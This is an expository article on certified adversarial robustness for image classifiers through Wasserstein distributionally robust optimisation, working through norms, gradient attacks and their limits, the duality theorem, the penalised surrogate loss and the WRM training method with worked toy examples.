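# Certified adversarial robustness through distributionally robust optimisation, and the size of perturbation it can guarantee

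## Adversarial perturbations, certificates and distances between distributions

Certified adversarial robustness is a branch of machine learning that seeks to prove how much damage small, deliberate changes to a model's inputs can do. A certificate is a computed bound on this damage, proven to hold for every change within a stated limit, including changes nobody has tried. One way to get such a bound uses distributionally robust optimisation, a theory from statistics and operations research for decisions that must hold up when the data follow a somewhat different distribution than expected. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) applied this theory to neural networks to derive a training method and a certificate.

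### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it "gibbon" after someone adds a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and reported that the altered images often fool other networks, even ones trained on different examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that networks give these wrong answers with high confidence. They attributed the vulnerability to the largely linear way networks respond to their inputs, since tiny changes in the harmful direction add up in a weighted sum over thousands of pixels. The problem has outlasted the networks of that period, as the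 title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, write the definition as two conditions. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a distance $d$, the altered input $x'$ is adversarial when

$$d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

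The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the adversary can make. The formula uses a small distance as an imperfect proxy for "looks the same" and does not model human vision. Researchers also study visible changes that would not mislead a driver, such as stickers on a stop sign, and these need a larger budget.

To a network, an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. If $\delta=x'-x$ is the list of changes, the two common ways of measuring it are the Euclidean norm, written $\ell_2$, and the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$:

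$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of about 0.031 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, while switching a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. The single switch is therefore about thirty times larger than the shift in the $\ell_\infty$ norm but smaller in the $\ell_2$ norm. A guaranteed radius can be interpreted only if the norm is known, and even then the radius alone does not show what a change of that size looks like in a picture.

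### Testing by attack and its limits

The evidence for an empirical defence is the trained model's accuracy under known attacks. Most of these attacks use the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient with respect to the input gives the direction in which small changes raise the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$ according to the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. Adversarial training, the best-known empirical defence, trains the model on the images these attacks produce.

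If the best available attack leaves a model with 60% accuracy, the model's true accuracy under attack is at most 60%, because a better attack might lower it further. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, describe certified methods as providing a lower bound on accuracy that holds for every permitted attack. Some certificates, including the one in Sinha and colleagues, give an upper bound on the average loss instead.

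In early 2018 it became clear how far apart the two sides can be. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as "teeming with defense methods". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from the conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, so existing attacks had failed even though harmful inputs still existed.

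Several defences first passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable derivative, then gave the result to an ordinary classifier. Since the cleaned image closely resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as normal but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when they computed the gradient. This simple approximation was good enough to attack the defences. With this and related techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one in part, all within the budgets the defenders had set. Without the adversarial training that some of the defences added, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven and below 10% for two more.

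The new attacks gave no reason to doubt the claims made for Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. But failed attacks alone cannot establish that a defence is robust, since, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They also listed five signs that a defence's gradients are useless to an attacker, and warned that the list might miss cases. Others still treated the list as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised this practice, because a defence can hide its gradients without showing the listed signs.

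If a proof of robustness is sound and its assumptions hold, no attack within the perturbation budget can break the guarantee. Athalye and colleagues therefore left two defences with provable claims out of their study, including the method of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. This exclusion is not evidence that the method would have performed well under their attacks. A provable guarantee can still be weak if it covers only a small budget or its bound is loose. Sinha and colleagues also note that exact verification of deep networks is NP-hard in general, and in practice it requires prohibitive computation even for small networks.

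### From average loss to the worst nearby distribution

Write $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of a model, $Z=(X,Y)$ for an input with its label, and $\ell(\theta;Z)$ for the loss. Ordinary training aims to make the average loss small over the distribution $P_0$ that generates the data:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

Since $P_0$ is unknown, in practice the average is taken over $n$ collected examples, each with weight $1/n$. This weighted sample is the empirical distribution $\widehat P_n$, and minimising the average over it is called empirical risk minimisation. This procedure does not penalise a model that is right on every collected image but wrong on images very close to each one.

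Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single distribution with a set $\mathcal P$ of candidates and prepares for the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance turned out to be too large, because very different distributions can share both. Later work mostly uses a ball around a reference distribution, usually the empirical distribution $\widehat P_n$, with a radius chosen by the user. At radius zero, the problem reduces to ordinary training. If the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution $P_0$, the worst-case average loss over the ball is also an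 upper bound on the average loss on new data.

The radius needs a notion of distance between distributions, and much of what a certificate is worth depends on which one it uses.

### The price of moving probability

Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place, and the transport cost $c(z,z_0)$ is the price of carrying one unit from $z_0$ to $z$. The Wasserstein distance is the bill for the cheapest plan that turns one pile into the other:

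$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z_0)\sim\pi}\big[c(z,z_0)\big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all plans, that is, over the joint distributions whose two margins are $P$ and $Q$.

As a small example, take one unit of sand, with half at position 0 on a line and half at position 3. The target pile has half at 3 and half at 6, and the cost of moving a unit of sand is the squared distance it travels. One plan shifts every grain by 3, for a total cost of 9. Another leaves the sand at 3 in place and moves the half at 0 to 6, for a total of ½ × 36 = 18. The lowest total any plan can achieve is 9, which is the distance between the two piles. Squaring penalises long moves more heavily; if the cost were plain distance, both plans would total 3.

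Conventions for the distance between distributions differ, which can mislead readers. Sinha and colleagues use the average cost itself, which is 9 in the example. Kuhn and colleagues, like many other authors, take a root of it, which gives 3, the root-mean-square distance the sand travelled. A budget $\rho$ on the average squared distance therefore corresponds to a radius of $\sqrt\rho$ in the rooted version.

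For labelled images, Sinha and colleagues charge the squared Euclidean distance between the images and make any change of label infinitely expensive:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\neq y'\}.$$

An adversary under this rule may disguise a handwritten 8, but may not declare that it was a 3 all along.

The main alternative to transport is the family of $f$-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities at each point. When $P$ puts no mass where $Q$ has none, the formula is $D_f(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q[f(dP/dQ)]$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses $f(s)=s\log s-s+1$, and the $\chi^2$-divergence uses $f(s)=(s-1)^2$. Both are infinite if $P$ puts any mass where $Q$ has none. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains that this happens because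 $f(s)/s$ grows without limit as $s$ increases.

A Kullback–Leibler ball of any finite radius around a finite sample contains only reweightings of the examples already collected. An adversary restricted to this ball can give more weight to sloppily written 8s, but cannot alter a pixel, because the altered image would have zero probability in the sample. A Wasserstein ball can also include distributions over new images. For example, moving every image in the sample by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 to a point where the sample has no image gives a distribution whose squared-distance transport cost from the original is at most 0.01, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite.

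Total variation, which uses $f(s)=\tfrac12|s-1|$, is an exception among the f-divergences because its ball admits unseen inputs, unless an extra condition excludes them, as in much of the literature. But it treats replacing a panda with a barely altered panda as equally large a change as replacing it with television static. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that neither total variation nor the Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the metric on the inputs, while the Wasserstein distance extends that geometry to distributions. The geometry is essential for adversarial examples because they are new inputs close to the original ones.

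### Two kinds of adversary

The pointwise adversary, a term from Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017), can move each input by at most the same fixed distance. Moving one input less does not allow it to move another further. Madry-style adversarial training trains models against this type of adversary, and most attacks in the literature are of this type.

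The distributional adversary faces a cap only on the average transport cost over the whole dataset, so it can move some inputs far and leave others unchanged. Bai and colleagues (2023) describe how to use this freedom well: perturb images near the decision boundary slightly, perturb images farther from it more, and leave unchanged any images the model already misclassifies.

Staib and Jegelka prove that, for the same radius and underlying distance, the distributional adversary can raise the average loss at least as much as the pointwise adversary. If the pointwise adversary moves every input by at most $\varepsilon$, then the average of the squared moves is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the resulting distribution lies inside the Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and the distributional adversary could have chosen it too. Any upper bound on the average loss against the distributional adversary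 therefore also holds against the pointwise one. The converse fails in general, and the stronger guarantee comes with a more pessimistic bound. The two adversaries coincide in the limiting case $p=\infty$, where the Wasserstein distance measures the longest single move instead of an average.

Staib and Jegelka also see a statistical benefit. If the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the training sample, a model that does well against distributional shifts of size $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ on the sample does equally well against pointwise changes of size $\varepsilon_2$ on the true distribution. However, Sinha and colleagues remark that in Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon_1$ may shrink prohibitively slowly as the sample grows, even in moderate dimensions. Images have thousands of dimensions. Sinha and colleagues use a different argument for their own guarantees on fresh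 data.

A Wasserstein ball contains a vast set of distributions, and for a deep network nobody knows how to search it exactly at an arbitrary radius. The method presented at ICLR 2018 replaces the fixed radius with a fixed penalty per unit of transport, which splits the problem into a separate one for each example. These problems are easy to solve for networks with smooth losses if the penalty is high enough. Sinha and colleagues report that training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training, and they claim rigorous guarantees only for "small to moderate" amounts of robustness. The last version of the paper, with Riccardo Volpi as an additional author, includes concrete smoothness bounds for neural networks, experiments on larger images, and measurements of the gap between the theoretical bounds and what attacks achieve.

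## Replacing the worst distribution with a penalty on each example

For a fixed model $\theta$, the distributional adversary looks for the highest average loss within the budget $\rho$:

$$V(\rho)=\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

Here $Q$ is the reference distribution, usually the training sample $\widehat P_n$. The search runs over infinitely many distributions, and the shared budget ties all the examples together. If the adversary may instead move every example any distance but incurs a penalty $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost, then moving one example doesn't affect the others, and the adversary can handle them one at a time.

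### The robust surrogate loss

For an example at $z_0$, the best result the paying adversary can get is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

This is the robust surrogate loss. It is never below the ordinary loss, because leaving the example unchanged incurs no penalty. It also never rises as $\gamma$ increases.

As a toy example without a network, suppose the loss on a number $z$ is $z^2$, the transport cost is $(z-z_0)^2$, the only data point is $z_0=1$, and $\gamma=3$. The adversary maximises $z^2-3(z-1)^2$. The derivative $2z-6(z-1)$ is zero at $z=1.5$, and the second derivative is $-4$, so this is the maximum. Moving the point from 1 to 1.5 raises the loss from 1 to 2.25. The transport cost of the move is 0.25, so the penalty is $3\times 0.25=0.75$ and the surrogate loss is $2.25-0.75=1.5$.

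For any $\gamma>1$, the same calculation gives an adversarial point of $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, with a transport cost of $1/(\gamma-1)^2$. The adversary moves the point to 1.1 when $\gamma=11$ and to 2 when $\gamma=2$. When $\gamma=1$, the squares cancel and leave $2z-1$, which grows without limit as $z$ increases. The growth is faster when $\gamma<1$, so the surrogate loss is infinite whenever $\gamma$ is 1 or less.

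A badly chosen transport cost can make the penalised loss infinite at every $\gamma$. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, point out that this happens when the loss grows faster than the transport cost, and that the worst average loss is then infinite at every positive budget. For example, the loss $z^2$ grows faster than the cost $|z-z_0|$. The adversary can move a fraction $\rho/d$ of the probability over a distance $d$, which uses exactly the budget $\rho$ but adds roughly $\rho d$ to the average loss, and nothing limits $d$. For images, the fixed range of pixel values prevents this, since a continuous loss has a finite maximum over that range.

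### The duality theorem

Sinha and colleagues state the link between budget and penalty as their Proposition 1. If the loss and the cost are continuous, then for any reference distribution $Q$ and any $\rho>0$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\big\}.$$

The right-hand side involves only a search for one number, $\gamma$, and a separate search around each data point. The result comes from Blanchet and Murthy.

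One half of the equality, that the left side is at most the right, has a short proof. Fix any $\gamma\ge0$ and any distribution $P$ within the budget. Since $\phi_\gamma$ is a supremum, every pair of points satisfies

$$\ell(\theta;z)\le\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)+\gamma\,c(z,z_0).$$

Now take a transport plan $\pi$ between $P$ and $Q$ and average both sides over the pairs $(z,z_0)$ it produces. The left side depends only on $z$, which has distribution $P$, and the surrogate only on $z_0$, which has distribution $Q$. Hence

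$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\le\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(z,z_0)].$$

This holds for every plan, so we can replace the last average with its lowest possible value, $W_c(P,Q)$, which is at most $\rho$. The average loss under $P$ is therefore at most $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$. Since $P$ and $\gamma$ were arbitrary, the inequality still holds after we take the supremum over $P$ and then the infimum over $\gamma$.

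The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, and even a poor choice of $\gamma$ gives a valid upper bound, so the certificate can rely on this half alone. In the toy case with a budget of 0.25, $\gamma=2$ gives the bound $0.5+2=2.5$, $\gamma=5$ gives $1.25+1.25=2.5$, and $\gamma=3$ gives $0.75+1.5=2.25$. Moving the point to 1.5 uses exactly the budget of 0.25 and produces a loss of 2.25, so no bound can be lower and 2.25 is the worst loss at that budget.

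Some $\gamma$ always closes the gap because the worst average loss $V(\rho)$ is a concave function of the budget $\rho$. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) base their proof on this concavity in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If one distribution is within a budget $\rho_1$ and another within $\rho_2$, an equal mixture of the two is within the average of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and its average loss is the average of theirs. Therefore, $V$ at the average budget is at least the average of $V(\rho_1)$ and $V(\rho_2)$.

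A concave curve lies below all its tangents, and at each budget inside its range the lowest tangent touches it. The tangent with slope $\gamma$ meets the vertical axis at height $\sup_\rho\{V(\rho)-\gamma\rho\}$. This is the best result for an adversary who has no cap on the budget but faces a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit. Such an adversary picks the best destination for each data point separately, so the height equals $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$. In the toy case, $V(\rho)=(1+\sqrt\rho)^2$. At $\rho=0.25$ the curve has height 2.25 and slope 3, so its tangent meets the axis at $2.25-0.75=1.5$, the surrogate loss found above. Going from a curve to the intercepts of its tangents is called a Legendre transform, and applying it twice recovers the curve.

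The concavity arises because probability can be split, whatever the shape of the loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the only data point is an image whose nearest misclassified neighbour is at a transport cost of 1. With a budget of 0.25, the adversary can move only a quarter of the image's probability, which amounts to attacking it one time in four and gives an error rate of 25%. The formula gives the same value, since the surrogate is $\max(1-\gamma,0)$ and $0.25\gamma+\max(1-\gamma,0)$ has its minimum, 0.25, at $\gamma=1$. A pointwise adversary with the corresponding radius of 0.5 could not cause this image to be misclassified.

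Blanchet and Murthy also describe the worst distribution, when one exists. It moves each data point to a maximiser of that point's penalised problem and uses the whole budget, unless the best $\gamma$ is zero. In that case, the budget is large enough to move every point to an input with the highest possible loss.

Their proof covers very general spaces, including those of random paths, by approximating them with a growing sequence of compact sets. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, which appeared a few days later, independently proved a similar theorem by constructing distributions that come arbitrarily close to the worst. Sinha and colleagues give a shorter proof for costs that are continuous and convex. Zhang and colleagues use weaker assumptions than any of these. Apart from basic conditions, they require only that choosing the best destination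 for each point separately and then averaging gives the same value as optimising over all transport plans at once, and they show that the formula fails without this.

The theorem excludes $\rho=0$ because the formula can fail in that case. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a single data point at 0, with a loss of 0 there and 1 everywhere else. Any positive budget, however small, allows a loss of 1. With no budget the loss is 0, but the right-hand side of the formula still equals 1.

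### Ruling out some changes

Because label changes have an infinite transport cost, no finite budget allows them, even with a tiny probability. The surrogate loss for an image $x_0$ with label $y_0$ becomes

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y_0))=\sup_x\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-\gamma\|x-x_0\|_2^2\},$$

and the adversary searches over images only. Proposition 1 as Sinha and colleagues word it assumes finite costs, but the theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows infinite ones. They also set $0\cdot\infty=\infty$, which keeps label changes forbidden even at $\gamma=0$, when all other moves are free.

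Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, argue against an infinite cost for changing a label because it means assuming that the input fully determines the label and that all the recorded labels are correct. They consider this untenable in most applications and prefer a finite cost $\kappa$ for flipping a label. In their two-class model, the adversary then takes the larger of the loss under the recorded label and the loss under the opposite label minus $\gamma\kappa$.

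The objection is weaker for adversarial images, where the attacker alters pixels and cannot access the records. But fixing the labels also fixes the share of each class, so a guarantee with this cost does not cover the case where handwritten 8s become twice as common, even if each 8 looks the same as before.

Infinite costs can also confine the adversary to part of an image. Sinha and colleagues mention attacks on a small fixed region, which one can model by charging the squared distance inside the region $R$ and an infinite amount for any change outside it:

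$$c_R(x,x')=\sum_{j\in R}(x_j-x'_j)^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{x_j\neq x'_j\text{ for some }j\notin R\}.$$

The search then runs only over the pixels in $R$. This suits a sticker on a known part of a road sign but gives no protection against one elsewhere.

### Linear models

For some models, the search around each data point can be solved exactly by hand. Suppose a classifier chooses between the labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$ by the sign of $\langle\beta,x\rangle$, a weighted sum of the input's entries. Logistic regression trains such a model with the loss $\log(1+e^{-y\langle\beta,x\rangle})$. Suppose also that the transport cost is the distance $\|x-x_0\|$ and that labels cannot change.

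Moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the weighted sum by at most $t\|\beta\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|\beta\|_*$ is the largest possible change per unit of distance. For Euclidean distance, this is just the Euclidean length of $\beta$. The loss never rises faster than the weighted sum changes, so if $\gamma\ge\|\beta\|_*$, moving the input never pays and the surrogate equals the ordinary loss. If $\gamma<\|\beta\|_*$, the surrogate is infinite, because far out in the worst direction the loss climbs at a rate that approaches $\|\beta\|_*$ and exceeds the price. The minimum in the duality formula is therefore at $\gamma=\|\beta\|_*$:

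$$V(\rho)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle\beta,x_i\rangle}\big)+\rho\,\|\beta\|_*.$$

This is ordinary logistic regression with an added penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting known as regularisation. The 2015 logistic regression paper derived the formula and showed that the strength of the penalty is the radius of a Wasserstein ball.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved the same kind of result for support vector machines, another type of linear classifier, and for linear regression. With squared loss and squared distance as the cost, the worst average loss of a linear regression is

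$$V(\rho)=\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+\sqrt\rho\,\|\beta\|_*\big)^2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the data. The toy case is a regression with weight 1, input 1 and target 0. Its mean squared error is 1, and at $\rho=0.25$ the formula gives $(1+0.5)^2=2.25$, as before.

In a recent exact result of this kind, *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) covers squared loss with Wasserstein distances of every order $p$ from 2 to infinity. It shows that the worst average loss equals the highest average loss an adversary can cause by moving each input $x_i$ by its own distance $t_i$, subject to $\frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\le\delta^p$ for a radius $\delta$. At $p=\infty$ every input has the same limit $\delta$, so the adversary is the pointwise one.

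Adding a second data point at 2 to the toy case shows how much the adversary gains by moving points different distances. At $\gamma=3$ the adversary moves the points from 1 and 2 to 1.5 and 3. The average transport cost is 0.625, and the average loss rises from 2.5 to 5.625. A pointwise adversary who moves both points by the root-mean-square distance, about 0.79, raises the average loss only to about 5.50. The penalty rate $\gamma$ is the same for both points, but moving the point at 2 by a given distance raises the loss more, so the first adversary moves it farther.

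None of these formulas carries over to a deep network, because they require the input to enter the loss through a single weighted sum, which a given perturbation changes by the same amount everywhere. A network's response to a perturbation depends on the input, and its loss can have many separate peaks. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) showed that under mild assumptions Wasserstein problems reduce to finite convex programs, often linear ones, but Sinha and colleagues note that such reductions work only for a limited class of convex losses and costs. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) gives exact reformulations for many linear models, but for neural networks it gives only an approximation by a regularised problem.

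The duality theorem holds for networks with a continuous loss, but computing the surrogate remains hard. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For these networks, Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard even when each entry of the input may only vary within a fixed interval.

### Fixing the penalty instead of the budget

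Training a model for a prescribed budget $\rho$ would mean minimising $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\widehat P_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$ over $\theta$ and $\gamma$ together. A large budget can call for a low $\gamma$, and at a low $\gamma$ the penalty is too weak to smooth out the peaks of the network's loss. Sinha and colleagues therefore "give up the requirement" of a prescribed $\rho$. They choose $\gamma$ in advance and solve

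$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_i).$$

The term $\gamma\rho$ drops out because it no longer affects which $\theta$ is best. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is high enough (above 1 in the toy case), each penalised search has a single peak that simple gradient steps can find. Madry-style adversarial training also searches around each example separately, but its fixed radius limits the search without changing the shape of the loss inside that radius, so the search can still get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest.

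The drawback of fixing the penalty is that the budget becomes a result of training. The achieved robustness $\hat\rho$, the average transport cost of the penalised adversary's perturbations, depends on the model as well as on $\gamma$. If the toy loss is changed to $az^2$ and $\gamma$ stays at 3, the transport cost is $(a/(3-a))^2$, which is 0.25 for $a=1$, 4 for $a=2$ and 0.04 for $a=0.5$. At the same penalty, a model that reacts less to its input is more robust but has a smaller $\hat\rho$, so ranking models by $\hat\rho$ alone would place the less robust one higher. Someone who needs $\hat\rho$ to match a particular budget has to train with several values of $\gamma$ and check the resulting $\hat\rho$ for each.

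Some budgets may not correspond to any useful penalty. For the single image with a right-or-wrong loss, the adversary moves the whole image if $\gamma<1$ and leaves it alone if $\gamma>1$, so it uses a budget of either 1 or 0. Every budget in between corresponds to $\gamma=1$, where moving and staying are equally good. When the adversary's search has a single peak, the best destination shifts gradually as $\gamma$ changes, so these jumps don't occur.

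A high penalty also limits the budget. The adversary never chooses a perturbation whose penalty exceeds the resulting increase in loss, so if the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, the achieved robustness is at most $M/\gamma$. The smoothness of the network determines how low $\gamma$ can go before the searches become unreliable, and therefore how large a budget the method can handle.

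## Training against the penalised adversary

Sinha and colleagues call their training procedure WRM. It adds one search to stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch. With weights $\theta^t$ after $t$ updates, a WRM update consists of three steps:

1. Draw an example $z^t$ from the data.
2. Hold the weights fixed, start at $z^t$, and climb the penalised loss $\ell(\theta^t;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z^t)$ by gradient ascent over $z$. Stop at an approximate maximiser $\hat z^t$.
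3. Update the weights as if $\hat z^t$ were the training example: $\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t-\alpha_t\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^t;\hat z^t)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size.

When the transport cost is the squared Euclidean distance, an ascent step of size $\eta$ is

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\big(\nabla_z\ell(\theta^t;z)-2\gamma(z-z^t)\big).$$

The loss gradient moves the image in the direction that worsens the model's prediction. The penalty term pulls it back towards the original, more strongly the further it has moved and the larger $\gamma$ is. The label does not change.

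Step 3 computes the exact gradient of the surrogate loss, even though it ignores how changing the weights moves the adversary's best point. Let $z^\star(\theta)$ be the maximiser for an example $z_0$, so that the surrogate loss is $\ell(\theta;z^\star(\theta))-\gamma\,c(z^\star(\theta),z_0)$. By the chain rule, its derivative has one part from the direct effect of $\theta$ and another from the movement of $z^\star$. The second part is zero because the penalised loss has zero slope in $z$ at its maximum. The transport cost does not depend directly on $\theta$, so the first part is just $\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;z^\star)$. This is Danskin's theorem, and it applies only if the search has found the true maximum, since an ascent that stops on a lower peak gives the gradient of a different function.

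### Why a high penalty leaves one peak

Suppose the loss gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance as the input moves. The loss can then rise above its tangent plane no faster than a parabola does:

$$\ell(z')\le\ell(z)+\langle\nabla\ell(z),z'-z\rangle+\tfrac L2\|z'-z\|_2^2.$$

Sinha and colleagues assume that the transport cost is 1-strongly convex, which means that it rises above its own tangent plane at least as fast as half the squared distance:

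$$c(z',z_0)\ge c(z,z_0)+\langle\nabla_z c(z,z_0),z'-z\rangle+\tfrac12\|z'-z\|_2^2.$$

Multiply this by $\gamma$, subtract it from the inequality for the loss, and write $g(z)=\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$. The result is

$$g(z')\le g(z)+\langle\nabla g(z),z'-z\rangle-\tfrac{\gamma-L}2\|z'-z\|_2^2.$$

If $\gamma>L$, then at any point where the gradient of $g$ is zero, the middle term vanishes and $g$ is strictly lower everywhere else. There can be only one such point, and it is the global maximum. This property, called strong concavity, guarantees that gradient ascent with suitable step sizes converges to this maximum from any starting point.

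The paper's general condition, $\gamma\ge L$, requires a penalty twice as large as necessary for the squared-distance cost used in its experiments. That cost rises above its tangent planes by exactly $\|z'-z\|_2^2$, twice what the assumption requires, so the last term becomes $-\tfrac{2\gamma-L}2\|z'-z\|_2^2$ and a penalty above $L/2$ is enough. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition in this form.

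The loss $1-\cos z$ illustrates the threshold. Its slope, $\sin z$, changes at a rate of at most 1, so $L=1$. For a data point at 0, the penalised loss is $1-\cos z-\gamma z^2$, which is concave exactly when $\gamma\ge\tfrac12$. At $\gamma=0.1$ the slope at the data point is zero, so an ascent that starts there doesn't move and returns 0. The true maximum is about 1.18, at a distance of about 2.6 from the data point.

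The penalty also determines how fast the search converges. With squared distance and a step size of $1/(2\gamma+L)$, each ascent step multiplies the remaining distance to the maximum by at most $2L/(2\gamma+L)$. At $\gamma=L$ this factor is 2/3, and fifteen steps leave at most about 0.2% of the original distance. At $\gamma=0.6L$, only slightly above the threshold, the factor is 10/11, and fifteen steps may leave up to about 24%.

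### What the convergence theorem promises

Strong concavity settles the search over inputs. The search over weights remains non-convex for a deep network, and there Sinha and colleagues prove the same kind of result that is known for ordinary training. Let $F(\theta)$ be the average surrogate loss. After $T$ updates with a suitable constant step size, their Theorem 2 gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta_F}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L}\,\epsilon,\qquad L_\phi=L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta z}L_{z\theta}}{\gamma-L}.$$

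The left side is the average squared slope of the objective over the course of training. The symbols on the right are:

- $\Delta_F$, an upper bound on how far the starting value of $F$ is above the lowest possible value;
- $\sigma^2$, a bound on the noise that comes from using one random example in place of the full average;
- $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta z}$, bounds on how fast the weight gradient changes when the weights or the input move;
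- $L_{z\theta}$, a bound on how fast the input gradient changes when the weights move;
- $L_\phi$, the resulting smoothness of the surrogate loss in the weights;
- $\epsilon$, the amount by which the ascent may fall short of the true maximum of the penalised loss.

A hundred times as many updates make the term with $\sqrt T$ ten times smaller, but they do not shrink the term with $\epsilon$. If the ascent stops $\epsilon$ below the maximum, strong concavity puts $\hat z^t$ within $\sqrt{2\epsilon/(\gamma-L)}$ of the true maximiser, and the weight gradient there is wrong by at most $L_{\theta z}$ times that distance. Squaring this product gives the fixed error in the theorem. Taking more ascent steps per update can remove it.

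Both terms grow without limit as $\gamma$ falls towards $L$. A stronger adversary therefore makes training slower and less exact well before the guarantee fails.

The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where the average surrogate loss is locally flat. This could be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. When the loss is convex in the weights, the method converges to the best weights at the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate, but the losses of deep networks are not convex in the weights. The theorem also does not establish how robust the final model will be.

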